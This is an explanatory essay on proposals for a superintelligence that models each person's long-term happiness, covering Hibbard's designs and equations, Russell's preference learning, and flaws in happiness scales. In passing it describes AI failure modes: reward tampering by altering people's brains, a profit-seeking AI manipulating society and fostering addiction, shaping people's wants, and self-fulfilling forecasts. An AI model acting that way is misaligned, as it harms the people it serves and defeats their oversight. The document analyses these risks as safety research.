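# Could a superintelligence model everyone's long-term happiness well enough to act on it safely?

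## What is being proposed, and what would have to be true for it to work?

In June 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that a safe superintelligence would model what makes every human being happy over the long run. He wrote that its basic value should be "collective long-term human happiness" (*Re: Two draft papers*, message to the SL4 mailing list, 7 June 2006). A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, and researchers have long argued about what it should aim at.

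The message was part of a dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, had drafted a book chapter that used an older article of Hibbard's as an example of technical failure, with a machine that might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces; Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) gives the background. Hibbard thought this too easy a target. He had by then dropped one idea from the older article, that engineers should fix in advance how the machine recognises people and their emotions. He asked critics to attack a stronger design, which would meet six conditions:

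1. The system recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human can, and keeps relearning how to do so as humans change, even if some of them become superintelligences.
2. It gives a person who has died the lowest possible happiness score, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines the happiness of many people in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to raise or lower the number of people.
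4. It counts unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and so concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
6. It develops models of how humans interact and of how their interactions affect the happiness of each.

Hibbard added that he did not have all the answers and that making the design work would require solutions to several unsolved problems.

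The rules about death, numbers and unhappiness determine how each person counts in the calculation. Take five people whose happiness is 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average is 6.8. If the unhappiest person dies and is dropped from the calculation, the average rises to 8, so a system that maximises the average could do so by killing that person. If the dead person is still counted, at 0, the average falls to 6.4, and killing no longer helps. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, had already proposed this fix for people whom nothing can console. The extra weight on unhappiness goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would want to make the worst-off as well off as possible.

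The bookkeeping, however, requires numbers about the future. Even a perfect reading of people's emotions shows only how they feel today. To choose between two courses of action, a system has to predict how each person's life would go under either of them, years from now, and this requires a model of that person. The forecasts also have to account for how people affect one another. If two people apply for the same job, separate models may predict that each would be happier with it, but only one of them can get it. The proposal therefore depends on the last two items of the list, the models of individuals and the models of their interactions. A *welfare model* is a model of one person that predicts how well that person's life would go under different courses of events.

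### How the models fit into the machine

Hibbard expected the system to work by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reward function is the rule that sets the reward in each situation. It is a type of utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that an agent tries to make as high as possible. AI researchers use "agent" to mean anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat.

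In the 2005 essay, Hibbard described a mind as a set of such learning processes. Each has a reward, inputs from and outputs to the world, and a discount rate, which sets how much a distant reward counts relative to a near one. Each also has a learning algorithm that includes a simulation model of the world, because an agent must work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. In this design, human happiness is the reward, and the welfare models are the part of the simulation that deals with people. The discount rate has to favour the long term heavily, or the machine will pander to immediate pleasure. Hibbard later turned the design into equations.

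Hibbard argued in 2005 that a machine could hold so many models because its capacity to know people would not be limited as ours is. Humans can know about 200 other people well, he wrote, whereas nothing would limit the number of people whom ever more intelligent machines could know, or converse with at the same time. This leaves open how well a machine would know each person, and even if it knew someone well, it might still forecast badly. A woman who has been married to a man for thirty years may misjudge whether retirement will suit him. Hibbard also recognized that such knowledge would bring great power to predict and manipulate economics and politics. A decade later, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) called his own design "collectivist and intrusive" and admitted that it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He kept to it because he feared that competition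 among several powerful AI systems could endanger people.

### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related proposal in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* (Gardels reprints the central passage in *Human-Compatible AI*). Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". He rejects installing values in a machine, because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. In principle, a machine could learn billions of predictive models, one for each person on Earth. Russell did not think this was too much to ask of future systems, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

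The comparison with Facebook shows only that a computer system can keep a separate record for each of billions of people. A record can help a company choose what to show someone without containing any information about which of two lives that person would rather lead.

In Russell's version, the machine is uncertain about what people want. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he described a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport. A car of the usual design treats reaching the airport as its only objective. But the passenger may get a call from a hospital about an injured child, and the instruction reflected only a small part of the passenger's preferences, which the machine knows incompletely. A machine designed to account for this has a reason to ask before it acts. Russell uses this idea in what he calls assistance games, in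 which a machine must help a person whose goals it can only infer. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he said in October 2026 that machines which know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal, and that it is a mistake to treat alignment as a single step after which the system can run by itself.

Hibbard and Russell also differ in their targets. Hibbard's is happiness, by which he meant long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He chose it because it lets each person express their own well-being, and he thought no other measure respected freedom as well. Russell's target is preference, a person's ranking of one outcome above another. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book, Russell means a choice between whole lives, as if a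 person could watch a film of each one from start to finish and then pick.

The two targets often recommend the same action, but they sometimes conflict. Suppose a doctor would choose ten exhausting years in a war zone over a comfortable practice at home, knowing that the practice would be the more satisfying life. A machine that serves preferences would help the doctor go, while one that serves life satisfaction would have a reason to keep the doctor at home. Conversely, someone might long for a career that will make them miserable. The film can reduce the conflict in this case, since a person who had watched that career to its end might no longer want it. It doesn't resolve the doctor's case, because the doctor already knew which life would be more satisfying. A welfare model can serve either target, but its builders have to decide which one they mean by "how well a life goes".

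### What would have to hold

Could a superintelligence act safely on such models? Seven requirements stand between the proposal and a yes.

The target needs a definite meaning and a scale that works across people. Averaging happiness makes sense only if a 7 stands for the same amount of happiness for everyone. Russell told Gardels that a machine could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Decisions affecting only Chinese people would then reflect their supposed communitarian values, he said, while those affecting only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism, and those affecting both groups would involve a trade-off. Adding utilities also requires a common unit. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists comparing preferences between people among the open research problems.

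The system must also be able to learn the target from evidence it can get. Hibbard would use people's expressions of happiness. Russell would use everything humans do and have done, including every book and film and even a refusal to answer a question. Such evidence can mislead. A chess player who loses has made a move that led to the loss, and a machine that assumed every move reflected what the player wanted would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

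Hibbard's condition requires knowing what produces long-term happiness in each human, so the forecasts have to be accurate for individuals. That is much harder than being accurate about people in general. A life insurer, for example, can closely estimate how many of its forty-year-old customers will die this year without knowing which ones.

They also have to hold for individuals together, and Hibbard was cautious about this in 2005. He compared the problem to forecasting the weather, where small disturbances grow until no computer, however powerful, can forecast beyond a certain point. He thought minds were even harder to forecast because they make their own predictions; a driver who hears that a road will be jammed takes another one. He expected the difficulty to increase with intelligence. A superintelligence would therefore be better at forecasting, but its presence would also make the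 world less predictable.

The models would also have to account for changes in what people want. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should try to help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. He also warns that the machine might subtly alter someone's surroundings until that person wants things that are easier to provide. Such influence on what a person wants or values would not show up as a forecasting error, because the machine's own actions would have made the forecast come true.

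Even an accurate model of everyone's long-term happiness only describes that happiness, so the system must also aim to bring it about. Yudkowsky pressed Hibbard on this point.

Finally, whatever errors remain must do little harm. The harm depends less on the size of an error than on what the system does with the prediction and whether anyone can undo it. Russell says he wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race, and a machine that often brought the wrong pizza could still meet the second, more important goal. The less harm errors can do, the less strictly the other requirements apply. A system that gives advice or asks permission first can work with much worse models than one that changes billions of lives without asking.

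### Why good prediction is not enough

Most of these requirements concern knowledge, but knowledge alone would not make a system safe. An example from Hibbard's 2015 book helps to show why. A robot police officer sees a gunman taking aim at a victim. Each of the two may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a value, from 0 if both die to 1 if both are unhurt, and the victim's fate counts for more than the gunman's. For each possible action, the robot estimates the probability of every outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's value, and adds up the results. With Hibbard's numbers, shooting at the gunman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

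If every probability stays the same but the values change to 1 for any outcome that leaves the gunman unhurt and 0 for the rest, shooting scores 0.1 and holding fire scores 1. The robot then stands by while the gunman fires, even though its forecasts are as good as before. Russell makes a more general point about AI research, which has so far tried to make machines more skilled at deciding. He says this skill does not lead to better decisions where a machine's objectives differ from people's.

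Hibbard's second example is closer to his own proposal. A corporation named Omniscience supplies everyone with an electronic companion, and its central AI combines what it learns about each customer into a model of human society. The model covers friendships, business relations, who influences whom, and which ideas will spread by word of mouth. This is nearly what Hibbard asked for in 2006, when he proposed modelling people and their interactions. The chief executive cannot understand the model, gives up, and tells the AI to maximise profits. The AI may then stir up a public movement against AI regulation, encourage people to become addicted to their companions, put social pressure on people without one, and blame others for the harm. Nobody at the company needs to intend any of this, and a more accurate model of society would make the AI better at all of it.

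## How would a system built on models of every person choose its actions?

In chapters 6 and 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes an alternative to telling an AI that understands a whole society to "maximise profits". The AI would simulate every person, have the simulated people rate possible futures, and take the action with the best-rated consequences. The idea goes back to 2012, when Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* first divided the work between two agents.

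This design relies on people's ratings of futures because people are bad at writing down what they value. In experiments that Hibbard cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had picked it. A machine might do better by learning values from observation, much as translation software improved once it learned from large samples of text instead of hand-written rules. But this approach is circular, because learning human values requires a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows those values. To avoid this, Hibbard proposes building one agent that learns without acting and a second that acts on what the first has learned.

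### The first stage: learning without acting

Time runs in steps. At each step an agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the list of all actions and observations so far is its history, written h. The first-stage agent, π_model, searches for the computer program that best explains this history. Each program q is a possible model of the world, which responds to actions by producing observations with certain probabilities. The agent picks

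λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × φ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h. φ(q) is the program's prior probability, 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves it. In one of Hibbard's examples, the observations are 1, 0, 1, and a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. Its P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program that lists "1, 0, 1" has a P(h | q) of 1. If it is three bits longer, its prior is an eighth of the first program's. Multiplying each P(h | q) by the program's prior then gives 0.128 times the first program's prior for the first program and 0.125 times that prior for the second, so the first scores slightly higher.

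π_model needs a history that contains actions to learn how the world responds to them, but for safety it may not act itself. Hibbard therefore has surrogates act instead. These are separate AI agents that each communicate with a single person. π_model observes these conversations, along with people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, for a period that its designers set. The surrogates do not communicate with one another, so Hibbard argues that none of them can build up a model of society as Omniscience's AI did. At the end of the period, when the history is h_m, π_model reports the best program, q_m.

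### The second stage: asking simulated people

The second agent, π_act, takes real actions. To compare them, it runs q_m forward to a possible future and asks the simulated version of each person, in ordinary language, to rate that future from 0 to 1. Simulated parents or guardians answer for young children. The designers don't need to understand how the program represents a person, because π_act only has to ask the question and read the answer.

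Equation 7.7 turns one person's possible answers into a single number:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z′)

The symbols mean the following:

- d is one person, and D is the list of all of them.
- z′ is one way the future could unfold inside the model, as a sequence of the program's internal states.
- h_d(z′) is what d experiences in that future.
- u_d(z′) stands for the values that d holds in that future. The whole left side is therefore the rating that the future d gives to d's own recent experience.
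- z″ is a continuation of z′ in which π_act asks the question and d answers within a reasonable time. Both sums (Σ) run over all such continuations.
- w(z″) is the answer d gives in that continuation.
- P(z″ | z′) is the probability that the program continues from z′ to z″.

The program has random elements, so a simulated person may answer differently on different runs. Suppose she answers 0.8 with probability 0.5, answers 0.6 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Dividing it by the probability that she answers, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, gives a rating of 0.725.

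Equation 7.8 then averages over everyone:

u(h′, z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) ÷ |D|

This time the sum runs over everyone in D, and |D| is the number of people in D. The history h′ extends h_m with the actions and observations from the future z′. Many internal histories z′ can fit the same h′, so π_act weights each by its probability and adds up the results to get the history's utility, u(h′).

From here π_act plans much as a chess program does:

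v(h) = u(h) + γ × the highest v(ha) that any action a offers

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The value v of a history is its utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation o. (ha means history h followed by action a, and hao adds the observation.) The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and Hibbard wants it close to 1. If each step lasts a year, a rating thirty years away keeps 74% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but only 4% when γ is 0.9. The system therefore accounts for the long term by adding up many ratings over time, not through any single rating.

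The ratings apply to the state of the modelled world, not to the machine's sensor readings. Hibbard introduced this feature in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) to stop a machine from feeding itself pleasant but false observations. A machine that falsifies its observations loses track of the world, so it predicts the world less well and scores lower. He demonstrated this for two small artificial worlds but did not prove it for agents in general.

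Hibbard also expects averaging over a large population to cancel out inconsistencies in how people rate things. Averaging can cancel random errors, but not errors that lean the same way. Suppose 52 of 100 people support a plan and the rest oppose it. If a model predicts 90 of their votes correctly but mistakes ten supporters for opponents, the predicted result is 42 to 58. Online consultation platforms increasingly use predictions to fill in missing votes. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) warn that these predictions can amplify, suppress or reorder the support people actually expressed. They propose testing whether predicted votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion, and have assembled four consultations with more than 90,000 participants to do so.

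Researchers have also tried something close to equation 7.8 on a small scale. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes this approach, called virtual democracy, as predicting each stakeholder's preferences over the available options and then combining the predictions. It lists applications to autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange. In a simulation for *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), software learned the preferences of 20 artificial voters from their choices between pairs of options. It reached 84.3% accuracy after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. This task was far easier than predicting real people, because the researchers had generated the voters with the same kind of formula that the software fitted. These systems also choose from a fixed set of options, whereas Hibbard's simulated people would have to rate whole futures that nobody has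 listed in advance.

### Who does the rating, and who counts

Hibbard himself points out that Equation 7.7 is flawed because it uses future people's ratings of their own lives, and π_act can change those people. One of his drawings shows an AI operating on a man's brain so that the man will reward it whether or not it helps him.

The amended version, equation 7.9, has present people rate future worlds:

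u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z_x)

Here z_x is the model's state history up to the moment of rating, and z″ now continues z_x instead of z′. π_act runs two copies of the model, one stopped at z_x and one at z′. The simulated present person uses interactive images and sound to explore a short stretch at the end of the future world, steering the view, and then gives a rating.

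The next equations extend this to the whole population. The recorded history up to the rating, h_x, does not fully determine d's state, so equation 7.10 averages over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Equation 7.11 averages over people, and 7.12 over the ways the future could unfold. Equation 7.13 sets the moment of rating to h_m, when π_act starts acting. Since all the ratings come from people as they are at that moment, π_act cannot raise its score by making them easier to please later.

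The amendment also changes what the number measures. In equation 7.7, a person reports satisfaction with their own life, which is close to what Hibbard means by happiness. In equation 7.9, a present person judges a world that they only visit, which is close to Russell's film of a possible life. Hibbard (2019) noted the resemblance in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* and said he preferred interactive visualisation to films. The doctor who would choose ten exhausting years in a war zone would now get them, since the present doctor rates that future higher. People may also base their ratings on concern for others. The simulated people's ratings are therefore votes on possible futures as much as measures of welfare.

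A short visit can also mislead, because a visitor may see a clean hospital and miss the two-year waiting list. Hibbard concedes that visualising a future is less accurate than living in it, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that people will collectively rate catastrophes low.

Dead people count as 0, as in the 2006 proposal. But Hibbard's rule applies to people who are dead at z_x, the moment of rating, and everyone on the list is alive when π_act starts work. Read literally, the rule lets a living person rate a future in which they will have died, so a parent who would die to save a child might give that future 0.9. To rule out such trades, the designers would have to apply the 0 to deaths in z′ as well.

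The list D contains the people alive at h_m and stays fixed while π_act compares futures. Otherwise π_act could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. If three people rate a future at 0.6 and the machine adds seven who rate it at 0.95, the average rises to 0.845, although the original three are no better off. But a fixed list leaves out every child born later, whose welfare then matters only as far as present people care about it. Hibbard suggests updating the list from time to time, with its current members deciding by consensus who counts as human. He would also have the machine relearn people's values, which carries its own risks.

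### Helping the worst off

A plain average ignores how the ratings are spread. Hibbard considers the rule associated with Rawls, which judges each future by its lowest rating (equation 7.14). He settles on a compromise, equation 7.15, which passes every rating through a function f before averaging. The function must be concave, meaning here that it always rises but less and less steeply. If f is the square root, for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.131 to f, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.054, so π_act raises the average more by helping the person at 0.1.

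Suppose three people rate two futures:

| Future | Ratings | Average | Average of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.738 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.6 |

A, in which two people do very well and one does badly, has the higher plain average, but B has the higher average of square roots and the higher minimum.

The minimum fails when one person scores 0 whatever happens, because that person has died or because nothing can console them. Suppose this is true of the third person, and add a future C that is bad for everybody:

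| Future | Ratings | Average | Average of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.400 | 0.516 | 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.067 | 0.211 | 0 |

All three futures now have the same minimum, so a machine that follows this rule has no reason to prefer A to C. With billions of people on the list, some of whom die every day, it would almost immediately be unable to choose between futures. Dropping the third person from the calculation would let it choose again, but would also give it a reason to kill whoever is worst off. Under equation 7.15, a constant 0 lowers every total equally and leaves the order of the futures unchanged.

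The choice of f affects how much the machine protects people who are badly off. Raising each rating to the power 0.9 also satisfies Hibbard's conditions, but it gives the original future A a score of 0.648 and the original B 0.631, so the machine picks A. Hibbard later called the function "a hack" and saw no good theoretical answer. Combining people's ratings also requires a common scale, but Hibbard only restricts everyone's ratings to the same range, on the principle of one person, one vote.

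### Is the first stage harmless?

Hibbard states in Proposition 7.1 that π_model will report its model accurately and will take no other action that its designers did not intend. In the proof, π_model in effect maximises P(h_m | q) × φ(q), which depends only on the history and the program. The history is complete before π_model reports anything, so a false report cannot increase this value. π_model also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report, so it cannot shape the report to bring about some effect.

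This is correct for the agent that Hibbard defines, a mathematical ideal that finds the best program exactly. But a real system would reach an approximate answer through training, which can produce something other than a pure calculation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study a modern counterpart, a predictor that learns from fixed data and gets no feedback from the effects of its own predictions. They show that the probability of training yielding a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but they do not prove it.

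A critic may object that training could create a hidden goal-seeking process inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to give many coordinated wrong answers to do serious harm, that few predictors would do this by accident, and that nothing in the training rewards it. They concede that a system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that their method could miss these. Their argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data.

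Unintended errors matter for Hibbard's design as well. His π_model returns the program that best fits the history, but Hibbard shows elsewhere in the book that this may not be the program that produced it. Moreover, the history records how people respond to surrogates. A superintelligence would do things no surrogate has done, and the program would have to extrapolate to predict how people would respond to them.

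The proof covers a single round of learning, but π_act is meant to relearn its model periodically from a history that its own actions helped shape. Each round still fits the model to a fixed record. But if the engineers keep whichever version of the learner has made the best forecasts, judged after people have acted on them, they would favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse forecasters whose predictions can affect the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 60% would be accurate, but so would one of 90%, because it would frighten more depositors. Under a standard scoring rule, which normally rewards honesty, the 60% forecast scores 0.52 on average and the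 90% forecast 0.82, because the outcome has become more certain. They also prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. An AI that engineers selected for high scores under such a rule would do best if people became more predictable.

The proposition also leaves out the surrogates, which do act. Hibbard's 2012 paper requires them to be "safe, human-level" agents, so billions of AI systems must already be safe before the first stage begins. The surrogates talk with people throughout the learning period and may change what those people want. Today's language models learn a great deal about society from text before they talk to anyone, so surrogates that were kept apart would still know about it.

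Hibbard acknowledges that he offers no proof that π_act avoids all unintended behaviour in the second stage. He argues that every sane person would rate human extinction close to 0, so an agent that maximises the ratings will not cause it. This protects people only from actions that the model correctly predicts would lead to extinction, because the simulated people cannot give a low rating to a future they never see.

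### What a real machine could compute

Hibbard admits that his equations "cannot be computed exactly using resources available in this universe". In principle, the agent can find the best program by checking every program of up to n bits, where n is the length of a list of its observations. That list always fits the history, and any longer program has too low a prior probability to beat it. But for a history of 1,000 bits, about as long as a text message, this can already mean checking some 2^1,000 programs, a number with 302 digits.

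The ratings are no easier to obtain. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead produces 10^20 histories. For each history, the system would have to simulate some eight billion people exploring a future world and rating it. These simulated people might be detailed enough for their own welfare to matter. Hibbard himself concluded in 2019 that the agent is finitely computable but "not practically computable".

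Hibbard suggests several approximations. The machine could rate a random sample of the ways a future might unfold instead of all of them. It could split its model of the world into modules, so that a conversation with one simulated person runs only the part that deals with that person. Programmers could supply ready-made functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes, which would narrow the search for a good program. In chapter 8, he replaces the chess-like search through futures with an agent that learns from experience which actions have led to high ratings.

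These shortcuts work better for ordinary outcomes than for rare ones. A random sample of 10,000 futures gives an estimate of the average rating with a typical error of at most 0.005. But a disaster with a probability of one in a million has a 99% chance of not appearing in that sample. An agent that learns from past ratings has the same difficulty with an action that nobody has tried. Hibbard would delay the handover from the first agent to the second until the estimated errors fall below a set limit. Estimates based on everyday outcomes could meet that limit while the model was still badly wrong about rare, irreversible ones.

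## What is long-term happiness, and can it be measured on one scale for everyone?

Hibbard's machine asks every simulated person for a number and averages the answers. The average is useful only if the numbers measure what makes a life go well and a given number represents the same amount of it for everyone. Philosophers have debated the first condition since antiquity, and economists the second for about a century.

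### Five accounts of a good life

There are at least five accounts of what makes a life good for the person who lives it:

- Hedonists count pleasure and pain as people feel them, moment by moment, and add them up over a lifetime.
- Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole.
- Eudaimonic well-being, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing, consists in functioning well, for instance by having a purpose and using one's abilities.
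- On the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the world is as the person wants it to be, even if the person never finds out.
- Objective-list theories name goods such as knowledge and friendship, which benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

In ordinary lives these mostly go together. Someone with close friends and absorbing work will probably do well on all five. But a superintelligence could create lives that do well on some and badly on others, and it would have a reason to do so if such lives scored higher.

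In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like while you float in a tank, believing that all of it is real. A person in the tank who seems to be writing a great novel may feel as much pleasure as a real novelist and be just as satisfied with life. Accounts based on pleasure or life satisfaction would then rank the two lives equally. The preference account ranks the tank lower for anyone who wants to write a novel and not merely to feel that they have, and an objective list that includes achievement ranks it lower for everyone.

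*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses a variation of this case to argue against programming a superintelligence to maximise pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky similarly says he wants a life with real complications, not just the feeling of them. But refusing the tank doesn't prove that a good life requires more than pleasure and satisfaction. People may refuse because they distrust the tank, or because they want things that don't make their own lives better.

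Pleasure and satisfaction can also conflict. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people kept the hand in for 30 seconds longer while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained more pain. A measure that adds up pain moment by moment would therefore rank the two trials differently from one based on people's later judgements. A machine that maximised remembered happiness might prolong an ordeal to give it a milder ending.

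Hibbard chose life satisfaction. In his 2005 essay, he cites a paradox he credits to the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl: people who chase immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while people with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. He thought the pleasure-seekers gave too much weight to the near future and misjudged what would make them happy. He also wrote that psychologists who disagree about well-being are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction, and cited a 2001 review by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. But that review contrasts functioning well with feeling good, and it groups life satisfaction with feeling good. A machine that treats purpose only as a cause of satisfaction can leave it out if it finds an easier way to satisfy people, who would still lack something if purpose is part of well-being.

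### Leaving the pleasure centres on

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that a machine trained on happy faces and voices would be "satisfied by euphoride", an imaginary drug. Hibbard (2003) quotes him in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Three years later Robin Powell, who also wrote on the SL4 mailing list, raised the same objection to the design with six conditions. Hibbard (2006) reproduces the exchange in *Two draft papers*.

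Powell argued that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and just leave them on. Hibbard answered that drug-induced ecstasy is not the only form of happiness, and that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that it would then target the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard responded that most people would not recognise someone in this state as satisfied with life. He said they recognise satisfaction in people who are physically and socially active, have love and meaningful work, and share curious conversation, and that the machine would recognise it in the same way. He asked why a machine that understood people at least as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could clearly see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy.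 Hibbard replied that what people say, and the whole way they live, express their emotions.

This is a good reply to the first version of the objection, because a machine that aims at life satisfaction, as people understand the term, has no reason to settle for pleasure. The second version is harder to answer. Suppose the machine alters a woman's brain so that she lies in bed all day and sincerely rates her life 10 out of 10, year after year. Hibbard can deny that she is satisfied only by relying on what other people recognise as a satisfied life, and the features they look for amount to an objective list. Yet he chose happiness as the target because it lets each person express their own well-being. In his later book, he again prefers subjective judgments, because an objective measure would depend on rules and possibly on other people's judgments, which may be ambiguous or corrupt. The list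 would also wrongly count a contented hermit as dissatisfied, because hermits have little social life and no conversation.

The reply also assumes that the machine would aim at what people mean by satisfaction, not at some measurable sign of it. The constant relearning that Hibbard asked for adds another risk, because if the machine had already switched on most people's satisfaction centres, it might learn from those people that this is what a satisfied life looks like.

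Hibbard has a better answer in the book's amended equations, where people as they are now rate the future in which everyone lies in bed. Most of them would presumably rate it low. But this protects people through their present preferences, which is close to what Powell had asked for, so it depends on what those preferences are. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay in favour of engineering lifelong happiness, argues that critics judge the idea by misleading stereotypes such as soma, the pleasure drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If most people came to agree with the essay, the machine would go ahead.

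### What a 7 means

Suppose the designers settle on life satisfaction anyway. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The answers do contain information. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health had a nearly straight-line relationship with later actions such as leaving a job or moving home.

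But the scale only puts answers in order, so it doesn't show whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and averages depend on this. Suppose both people in one group answer 6, while two people in another answer 3 and 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first group looks happier. But if each step above 6 is twice as large as the steps below it, the 8 should count as 10. The second group's average is then 6.5, which reverses the ranking even though the answers are the same.

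*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that this problem is general. When people choose among answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", researchers can almost never tell which of two groups is happier on average without assuming something about how happiness is distributed. In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and could reverse all of them by stretching the scale.

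One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, which is that countries do not seem to get happier as they get richer. If happiness follows a bell curve, average happiness in American surveys from 1973 to 2006 fell slightly as national income rose. The spread of happiness also narrowed, leaving fewer people very unhappy. If the steps at the unhappy end of the scale are larger than they look, this narrowing raises the average more. Stretching that end moderately brought the relation between income and average happiness to about zero. Stretching it further made the relation positive, but only a much stronger stretch made it statistically significant.

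Hibbard's function f stretches the scale in the same way by giving low ratings extra weight. The extra weight could express a moral view that the worst off have priority, or it could correct for one-point steps that reflect larger differences in happiness at the bottom of the scale. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the extra weight serves each purpose. A designer who wants to do both could easily count the same misery twice.

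Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to find out how much stretching is realistic. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives, and then to drag sliders along a line to show how far apart they had imagined the numbers to be. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 after corrections, and about 36% of participants said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave averages from 0.12 to 0.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this stretching mild, but a scale also scores 0.17 if five of its ten steps are three times as large as the other five.

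They then re-ran 1,610 analyses from 73 economics papers on well-being, with 28,522 estimates in total. Some stretch of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but a stretch of realistic size could reverse only about 25%. Almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers' conclusions rested on changed sign under realistic stretching. This is a strong reply to Bond and Lang on the direction of effects, but it helps a welfare machine less, because the relative sizes of effects were much more fragile. Even realistic stretching changed how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. A government can act on the knowledge that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but a machine choosing between preventing one job loss and giving a hundred people a small pay rise also needs an estimate of how much each would change satisfaction.

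Other researchers have replied to Bond and Lang by comparing medians, the middle answers, because stretching the scale cannot change which of two medians is higher. But a machine that maximised the median could ignore the least happy people. In the earlier example of five people at 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2, the median stays at 8 even if the unhappiest person falls to 0.

### When two people use the scale differently

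People also differ in how they use the same scale. Some answer only with a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, so researchers have underestimated how much both contribute to life satisfaction. Bond and Lang point out that surveys with three possible answers cannot show whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Whenever the data allowed them to test the hypothesis that groups used the answers in the same way, they rejected it.

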